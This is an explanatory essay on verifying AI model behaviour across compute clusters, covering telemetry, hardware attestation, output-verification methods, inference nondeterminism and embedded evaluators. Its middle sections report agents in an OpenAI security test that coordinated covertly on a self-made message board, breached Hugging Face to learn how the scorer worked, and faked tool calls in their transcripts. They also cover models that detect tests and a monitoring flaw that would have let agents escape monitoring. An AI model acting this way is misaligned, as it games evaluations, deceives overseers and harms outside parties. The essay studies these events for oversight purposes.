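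Even a small error rate produces many false alarms on a large cluster. The classifier labelled about 3.1% of non-training windows as training. If 10,000 GPUs were all running inference, it would wrongly flag around 300 of them in any half-minute. An auditor could reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold or waiting for several suspicious windows in a row, but would then miss more real training. The experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time, so they don't show how well the method would work on a training run that spans thousands.

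This sort of classifier could be valuable for an agreement to slow AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, describes a temporary pause in which companies might have to spend all their computing power on inference. An auditor who could detect training could check that directly.

It would help little in comparing the model on A with the model on B. Both clusters answer the 500 tasks by inference, so even a perfect classifier would give them the same label, and it would give that label to a model that refused all 500. At most, the evaluator could confirm that B's answers weren't slowed by someone training another model on its GPUs during the test.

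More detailed counters can reveal somewhat more. Rahman and Tajdari describe another method, WAVE, which sorted inference workloads into families with 87% to 93% accuracy. But the tool that collected its counters added at least 1,200% to the running time, so a one-hour test would take 13 hours or more, and a delay that long could change the scores. Knowing a workload's family would also not tell the evaluator whether the model's answers were right.

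### Attestation and separate sensors

This assumes the readings are real. The operator usually controls the software that collects and sends the readings, so it could alter them or send readings from a different run. An honest operator can also send the wrong data by mistake. The problem is smaller when a developer rents its GPUs, because the cloud company can take the readings itself and the developer doesn't control the machine's underlying software.

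Attestation addresses part of this. The chip's maker installs a secret key in the chip. When a verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip hashes its firmware, signs the hash and the number together, and returns the response. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the hash with a list of approved values. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old response. According to ServerNews, the approved values in NVIDIA's system, which Fleet Intelligence uses, correspond to particular versions of the GPU's start-up firmware.

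A valid statement is strong evidence that cluster B has a genuine chip with approved firmware. It doesn't show which model the chip is running, or protect a power reading after it has left the chip. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three further guarantees that a monitoring system would need from the hardware. The monitoring program must read the counters from a source that the operator can't tamper with, the readings must carry a signature all the way to the verifier, and the verifier must be able to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. They treat all three as work still to do.

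A public body would also have to trust the chip maker. It could keep its own list of approved firmware, but NVIDIA would still have made the key and written the firmware.

Sensors outside the server avoid some of these problems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check that measures the current flowing into a GPU and compares it with a reference for the work the operator has declared. The operator's software never handles the measurement, so it can't alter the reading. Rahman and Tajdari ran a simpler check on a desktop computer, using a smart plug at the wall to test the power the computer reported for 49 workloads.

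A match with the reference suggests that the GPU did the kind of work the operator declared. This holds only if the reference is sound, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* also tests the check with incomplete or corrupt references. If someone recorded the wrong workload as the reference, a perfect match would confirm the wrong workload. Someone other than the operator should therefore make or supervise the recording, and a public body would be a natural choice.

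Physical sensors can also reveal too much. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who had worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. This wouldn't matter for Apertus, because its design is already public, but a company with a secret model would have good reason to object to such sensors.

### Checking that the stated model wrote the answers

A verifier with its own copy of the model can use B's answers to check whether B loaded the right weights at the right precision, which neither a firmware signature nor a current sensor can show. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for this that allows for the small rounding differences between GPUs.

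A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Many serving engines, including vLLM, then add random noise to each score in proportion to the temperature and choose the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise.

The operator hands over the prompts, the answers, the seed and the settings. The verifier feeds each prompt and its finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. This is often three to five times faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens together. At every position, the verifier adds the same noise and finds the token that its own copy would have chosen. It then computes the gap

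δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

where *v* is the verifier's token, *c* is the token in the operator's answer, ℓ is the logit, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. If both chose the same token, the gap is zero.

Suppose the verifier's model gives "return" a logit of 14.2 and noise of −0.1, for a total of 14.1. It gives "print" a logit of 13.6 and noise of 0.4, for a total of 14.0. The verifier would choose "return". If B's answer has "print", the gap is only 0.1, which a rounding difference could easily explain. A gap of 5 would be much more suspicious. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with results from set-ups known to be correct.

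Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts. They varied the GPUs and software in ways that an honest operator might, and then introduced deliberate errors. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between operator and verifier, which is why the method needs many tokens to find a subtle fault. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

| Tokens checked | Weights cut to 4 bits | Cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
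|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty set-up looks worse than a batch from a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. The method quickly detects weights at much lower precision, a fault that could plausibly explain some of B's lost tasks. It has difficulty detecting the small change in temperature, because the correct set-ups in this comparison included different GPUs and the differences among them were large enough to hide the change. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that change.

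An evaluator who wants to avoid false accusations needs more tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues considered only thresholds that would wrongly flag at most 1% of correct batches, the figure for the 8-bit cache fell from 0.979 to 0.718 at 1,000 tokens but stayed at 1.000 at 10,000 tokens. Agents write a lot, so 10,000 tokens is a modest requirement. If task 212 took twelve model calls of about 400 tokens each, two or three such tasks would supply enough text.

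A more sensitive version compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. For the same model, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. But unlike the version that uses only tokens, it requires the operator to modify its serving software to save those records. The records also don't show whether the engine chose its tokens correctly.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the token version to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random noise and the need for a shared seed, and checked about 500,000 tokens from each company. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference. SiliconFlow's looked like those of an 8-bit model, which is what the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format,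 which probably accounted for much of their difference.

That audit is close to what our evaluator needs. It can detect whether B served the model differently from A, for example at lower precision or with a different prompt format, without relying on B's configuration record. It can't show which set-up is better. Karvonen and colleagues describe a high score as evidence of a different specification, not of worse quality.

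The verifier must have the model's weights. That's easy for the open-weight model on A and B, but for a closed model only the developer, or an auditor it trusts, could run the check. The verifier also needs the text of the prompts and answers, which operators may be unwilling to share. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts tokens and the larger one checks them.

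Cryptographic proofs could in principle let an operator prove that it ran a particular computation without revealing the model's weights, but they are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take more than 12 days to prove.

Even a perfect check would only confirm where the answers came from, but the evaluator could then be more confident that the traces and scores were attributed to the right model.

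### The problem with volunteers

The most obvious objection to the Observatory is that its first members would be the operators that cause the least concern. A Swiss public cluster that trains an open model has little to hide, while a company that planned to break an agreement could stay out. The author raises this objection and a more serious one, that a company might use voluntary participation to look cooperative without accepting real checks, and that governments might decide the voluntary version was enough.

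The author replies that the Observatory is meant to create a first shared measurement body, a public record of what real clusters look like, and a working example that institutions in different countries can join. It isn't meant to verify those companies, and the author accepts that it would fall well short of what an international treaty needs.

The reply is persuasive about the value of the data. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on a single consumer GPU, it often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. When they trained it on eight of their nine GPU models, it scored at least 99.4% on the ninth. Varied data helps a great deal, even if every contributor is trustworthy. A public archive could add AMD chips and Google's TPUs, which their study didn't cover.

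It is less persuasive on the worry that a voluntary scheme might replace a compulsory one. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a stricter approach, Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree to regulate AI chips together. Any data centre that trained AI would have to enter basic information, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. There would also have to be a way to prove that the data centre was running the code it claimed to run. Compulsion would bring in the operators who matter most, but proving what code is running depends on verification methods that are still immature, and volunteers could help to develop them.

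The Observatory could also help people compare a model's behaviour across clusters if it published prompts, answers and seeds from Apertus as well as device counters. Anyone with enough GPUs could then use the public weights to check that Apertus had generated those answers, and run the same prompts on a different cluster.

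## The case that evaluators need access and better tests more than shared telemetry

Suppose an evaluator ran every check described so far on clusters A and B, and the records showed that the same weights produced the answers, the settings matched, and the pass rates differed by less than a percentage point. The evaluator could then say that the model behaves much the same on both clusters while it works on those 500 tasks.

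Some evaluators think other gaps matter more than the lack of shared telemetry. They want to know what a model did during training, how its developer responds to warnings, and whether the model acts differently when it has no indication that it is being tested. A common log format won't provide this information if the developer keeps the relevant records to itself. These evaluators therefore want to place embedded evaluators in AI companies. These are outside researchers who work within a company for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal models, records and staff.

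### What a test before release can miss

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports the argument that a review at the end of development can't detect behaviour that appears during training or when a model's developer uses it internally. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this. According to OpenAI, the agents responsible mostly ran on an internal research model that it never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that agents had already learned to leave each other notes through channels nobody had set up for that purpose.

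Some risks depend on the company's procedures. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a run of the same security test. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. A new telemetry field would not have changed the decision in June, because the responders already had the data. An evaluator who could interview them might have found out why they thought it was safe to continue.

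A model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception by AI models, calls this "evaluation awareness" and argues that it weakens the evidence from tests. It proposes deeper access, including "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that awareness reached 20.6% in some experimental models, and that models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour.

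Shared telemetry wouldn't necessarily expose this. Suppose the harness leaves a file called grader.py visible to the agent on both A and B. The model finds the file and behaves well on both clusters, and the policy logs show the same low rate of refused requests. The comparison is fair, but both results could mislead the evaluator about how the model would act for a customer. If only A's set-up exposed the file, the refusal rates might differ, and the evaluator could easily attribute the difference to B's hardware.

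NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes evaluators with a broader doubt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, finds it very hard to ensure that results tell us much outside the tested setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that using several agents instead of a single model adds more sources of variation. Testing can still be useful, and Mallen thinks there is strong evidence that current models which cheat on tasks aren't doing so for some long-term goal.

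In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's rate of compromising computer systems during the security test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. These results were preliminary and came from the company whose model had caused the problem. If they hold up, two careful evaluators could test the same weights in different settings and reach very different conclusions.

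The test was also faulty. In OpenAI's runs, 198 of the test's 898 tasks were never solved by any model, and some of them were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had created. Better tasks would have given the agents less reason to look for ways to cheat.

Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose the agent on cluster A cheated on 40 of the 310 tasks it solved. Its pass rate is 62% if the evaluator accepts those answers, 54% if it counts them as failures, and about 59% if it drops the 40 tasks. The choice can move the score by 8 points, twice the gap between A and B, and telemetry from the cluster cannot determine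 which treatment is right.

### The records that explained the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Around 700 of these agents joined the attack.

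The investigators relied mostly on text. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request more datasets.

A network log could show that an agent had reached private data at Hugging Face, but the agents' written reasoning indicated that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and cared less about stealing answers. It also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

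Infrastructure logs were more useful for detecting the problem and connecting the two companies' investigations. After the June alert, a second came on 5 July, after an internal server failed. A third, on 19 July, flagged unusual requests involving the accounts OpenAI's systems use to identify themselves. OpenAI then stopped the tests and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies could match their records because both had kept the exact identifiers.

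Device counters probably wouldn't have helped with either job, because they don't show what a model is writing. OpenAI now plans a common baseline of monitoring across its research systems. Its examples include identity and access, networking, and cluster management software, but not GPU readings.

OpenAI puts more weight on automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim with hindsight, and people had received earlier alerts and not stopped the tests. OpenAI's new procedure is therefore as important as the monitor. Under this procedure, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

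The transcripts had problems too. They didn't record when each action happened, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times and check their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which could have missed agents that used the board in other ways. OpenAI later supplied a broader set. The investigators then traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

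They couldn't read it all, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, which took about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. A shared format would make such records easier to search, but someone would still have to judge what the text meant.

Some agents had also altered their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes.

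The best argument for infrastructure records in this episode is that investigators can't tell from a transcript alone whether it is complete. If a monitor outside the agent's reach, such as Sentry, had recorded what the machine did, the investigators could have compared that record with the transcript.

### Why operators don't share the text

Operators have good reasons not to share more content, useful as it is. Customers put private material in their prompts. Some operators use confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even during processing, so the company running the machines can't read it. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends that logging of prompts and answers be off by default in such a system. The operator still gets readings of speed, errors and GPU use, along with attestation results and the digest of the container image. But the security log leaves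 out customer data and even the names of confidential models. An evaluator could use these records to confirm that two clusters ran the same image, but not to find out what the model wrote.

Some contracts go further and forbid the provider from keeping any of a customer's data. Dean and Larsen's proposed workload log makes an exception for these contracts. In those cases the text no longer exists, so an auditor can't obtain it after an incident.

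None of this protects customers in our example, because the evaluator wrote the 500 tasks. But the evaluator needs to keep its prompts private too. If B's operator also develops models and keeps the prompts, it could train its next model on them, and that model's score would mean very little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a workable arrangement has to protect both sides' privacy.

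Developers also worry about trade secrets. The private report on the Hugging Face attack quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so that version paraphrases others. Apollo Research suggests that an outside reviewer could study sensitive records and publish only the conclusion. This would protect the developer's secrets, but readers couldn't check the evidence and would have to trust the reviewer.

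That trust is harder to give when the developer controls what the reviewer can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In another exercise that summer, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings and the public got a broad summary. The two groups couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. The report on the attack was more open because it stated whether OpenAI had redacted anything important without an agreed explanation.

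### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms from their announcements:

| Evaluator | Question | Records or systems available | Main limit |
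|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records | Covers that run only, at first |
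| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | The models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can choose what to investigate within the run, and it will see transcripts, which most telemetry systems leave out. This access improves on testing a finished model from outside, although its scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

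Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules on publication. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Infobae adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

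Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat and only two seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a question that would include the decision of 27 June.

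Anthropic offers broader access, but its first embedded evaluator has commercial ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Other evaluators have published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial ties of this kind.

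### What the law requires

These arrangements are voluntary. According to NPR, no law yet requires third-party evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July that Illinois has passed a law with audits that begin in 2028. For now, developers have no general duty to admit auditors or show them transcripts.

California's SB 53 requires a different sort of disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. That approach doesn't require companies to keep every agent's transcript for a set period. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Courts can demand records in individual cases,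 but they can obtain only the records the company kept.

### Why embedded evaluators still need common records

An evaluator with on-site access still has to work with the logs kept there. If OpenAI's transcripts had included a time for each tool call, as an OpenTelemetry span does, Wijk and colleagues wouldn't have had to reconstruct the order of events. A common identifier for each agent could also have saved them from working out by hand which agent wrote each message.

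The need grows when evaluators work with more than one company. Apollo Research argues that outside groups can build expertise in detecting deception and apply it at several developers. As with the refusal counts on A and B, the findings would be comparable only if the companies counted the same kinds of action in their logs. Apollo would also need the harness and the standing instructions from each set of runs, since OpenAI's experiments suggest that these alone can change a rate a hundredfold.

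Access can also improve the records. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They needed access to the code to find it. A cluster with that flaw could produce a log in the right format with a misleadingly low count of bad behaviour.

How much access matters depends on the model. The model on clusters A and B has public weights, so an evaluator can already study its internal workings on another machine and mainly lacks good records from the two clusters. If only the developer can run a model, the evaluator needs access to its internal workings before the format of the logs matters much.

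## How much the cluster changes what a model does

The four views disagree first about how much the cluster changes a model's behaviour. If the effect is small, shared telemetry has little to explain, and evaluators could test a model wherever is convenient and focus on better tasks. If it is large, nobody can interpret a score without knowing which cluster produced it. Experiments so far suggest that moving a model to different hardware usually changes its exact words and shifts its score by a point or two. Mistakes in the software around the model can change its behaviour far more.

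### How rounding changes a word

A model calculates a score for every possible next token by adding up thousands of products. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

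Many clusters run models in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. Near 10, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart. If "return" scores 10.00 and "print" scores 10.01, both become 10.00, and the serving engine breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as choosing the token with the lower number in the model's vocabulary. The order of addition can change whether a score near a rounding boundary rounds up or down. For example, "print" ties with "return" if one order gives it 10.031, which rounds down to 10.00, but scores higher if another order gives it 10.032, which rounds up to 10.0625.

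Kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, determine the order in which it adds numbers. When a server processes a large batch of requests together, a kernel can give each of the chip's cores whole sums. A small batch has too few sums to keep every core busy, so a fast kernel splits each sum into pieces and adds the subtotals at the end. If task 212 reaches cluster A at midnight with two other requests, and cluster B at noon with 60, the two clusters may add the same numbers in different orders.

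*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation, that the order of additions depends on how the GPU happens to schedule its parallel work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, quotes this explanation and disputes it. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets identical results every time, and in the usual kernels for running a language model, the order doesn't depend on which core finishes first. The variation comes from the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

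The disagreement matters for telemetry because if the order depended on a race between cores, engineers couldn't use ordinary logs to explain a changed word. But the order depends mostly on the batch, and an engine could record the batch size at each step. vLLM's count of running requests is already a rough measure of this.

Thinking Machines Lab also measured the effect. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. Even at temperature zero, which should rule out random variation, the model produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter the rest of the answer.

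### How small chances add up

If each token has a probability *p* of changing, the probability of at least one change in an answer of *L* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If running a model on a different cluster has a 0.01% chance of changing each token, a 100-token answer will change about 1% of the time, a 1,000-token answer about 10% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about 63% of the time. Agents and reasoning models produce long outputs, so even a tiny difference between clusters is likely to show up somewhere in them.

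*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) estimates *p*, the chance that any given token changes, from two measurements. The gap between the scores of the best and second-best tokens was within 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and moving the model to a different type of GPU typically shifted that gap by 0.063 in bfloat16. A token can change only when the shift narrows the gap and is larger than it. These figures imply that *p* is roughly 0.2% to 0.5%, which would change 63% to 92% of 500-token answers.

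They then ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. At temperature zero, the answer text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and test. Their full prediction method was reasonably accurate, typically predicting a rate about 1.5 times the measured one. On a single type of GPU, changing only the batch altered up to 25% of answers.

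Explaining such a change requires records of the accelerator type, the number of GPUs, the engine version, the number format and the batch size. The scores of the top two tokens where the answers first differ would help even more. In Cooper and colleagues' bfloat16 runs, the typical gap between those scores was 0.125. A much larger gap would point to different weights or a different prompt, as with DiFR's check of B's answers.

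### Different words, similar scores

A different text often leads to the same result, since two differently worded solutions can both be correct. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They kept the temperature at zero and calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores, a measure of how far a typical score lies from the average. These are their results on two mathematics tests, in percentage points:

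| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems), bfloat16 | MATH500 (500 problems), bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure in the paper's abstract amounts to fewer than three answers, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems, the same model's scores varied by about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between set-ups. Most of the changes either didn't affect correctness or cancelled out, with some problems newly solved and others newly failed.

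Our two operators also have 500 tasks, and rounding on this scale would rarely produce a 4-point gap by itself. Agent tasks are probably noisier than mathematics problems, because a changed command can lead to a different error message and then a different next command. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between agent runs at temperature zero, though that figure includes everything that varied between their runs, not only rounding.

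Rounding affected the length of answers more than their correctness. On AIME, the first model's answers to the same problem varied in length across the 12 set-ups, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. If cluster B cuts answers off at 16,000 tokens, a rounding difference could push an otherwise correct solution past the limit and leave it unfinished. Cost and energy per task would also vary, even on clusters with equal pass rates.

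Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models at a temperature of 0.7 and compared average scores across six set-ups. For the first model on AIME in bfloat16, the standard deviation of those averages was 1.7 points with 16 runs per set-up and 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs, however, the more precise 32-bit format had a larger spread than bfloat16, probably because there were few problems.

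All these measurements across GPU types come from NVIDIA hardware. Cooper and colleagues describe getting identical results across vendors as an open problem. The rounding mechanism isn't specific to NVIDIA, and Thinking Machines Lab expects batch size to change results on TPUs and CPUs too. Neither group gives a figure for how much a score would change between, say, an NVIDIA cluster and an AMD one.

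### Making the output repeatable

An operator can remove the effect of other users' requests with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The simplest method is to divide up the work the same way every time. This is harder for attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens, because the text keeps growing. Thinking Machines Lab solved this by fixing the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

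With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. It took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much work into optimisation, so faster times may be possible, but an operator with paying customers might still object to a 60% delay.

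If cluster A has A100 GPUs and cluster B has H100s, both can run in this mode and still give different answers, though each would repeat its own answer exactly. The fastest way to divide up a calculation depends on the chip, and NVIDIA's Tensor Cores round intermediate results differently from one generation to the next, in ways NVIDIA doesn't document. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a different version of PyTorch, the software library many serving engines are built on, may change the result.

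Identical reruns can give an evaluator false confidence. If model A scored 62% on all ten, that would show only that the engine had repeated the same calculation. The evaluator still wouldn't know what model A would have scored with slightly different rounding, so they couldn't tell whether model B's 58% was unusual. Varying the random seed at a temperature above zero would be more informative.

Higher precision makes disagreements between chips much rarer. LayerCast, from Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits before using them. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, this cut the share of problems with different answers across GPU types to at most 0.51%. Each tenfold reduction in rounding error makes disagreements about ten times rarer, but no level of precision short of exact agreement eliminates them, because the chips still add in different orders.

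Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, fixes the order as well. It avoids Tensor Cores and uses only basic operations whose rounding follows a public standard. The main matrix calculations then agreed bit for bit on all three GPU types, and only one of the 12 combinations of model and test still showed a difference. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference, a single token among 381,426, to an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't control.

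ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But without Tensor Cores, the H100 loses its main advantage, and most of the model's layers ran faster on an L40S, so an operator is unlikely to serve customers this way. If the operator switched to ReproFuse only for the evaluation, the two clusters would be easier to compare, but the evaluator would be testing a set-up that customers never use. The configuration record should therefore include both the deterministic mode and the number format.

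### Faults on three kinds of chip

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a rare account of one company serving the same models on different makers' chips: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic aims for equal quality on all of them. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

The first was a routing error, not an arithmetic one. It sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The peak on Amazon's Bedrock service was 0.18%. A user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too, so some people had a much worse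 experience than others. A trace that recorded the server group and its maximum prompt length would have shown the mismatch on the first misrouted request.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that didn't belong, so an answer in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Both the text of the answer and the probability of each chosen token would reveal this. A trace that included the hardware type and the time of the last software update would have narrowed the search to one group of machines.

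The third was a fault in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes this sometimes returned completely wrong ones. An earlier patch for a different rounding problem had hidden the fault, which appeared when Anthropic removed the patch in late August, believing it had fixed the cause of the rounding problem. Useful records here would be the compiler version and settings, the batch size, and the probabilities of the top few tokens beside the token the engine output.

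This fault came and went according to unrelated details, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Turning on detailed recording for the 500 tasks might therefore have made it disappear, so an evaluator should run some of the tasks with the extra recording off.

Anthropic's standard tests didn't catch the problems because the scores were too noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown them what was wrong. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the servers that customers use. This supports the argument that better tests matter more than more telemetry. But Anthropic admitted that it had no clear way to connect users' complaints with recent changes to its systems, and shared records with time stamps and version numbers are good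 for making that connection. The postmortem doesn't report how much the faults lowered any test score.

### Broken prompts and lost tool calls

The largest effect in these studies came from text formatting. A chat template wraps each message in special markers that identify the speaker. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM and compared it with Moonshot's own service. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the vLLM set-up produced 218.

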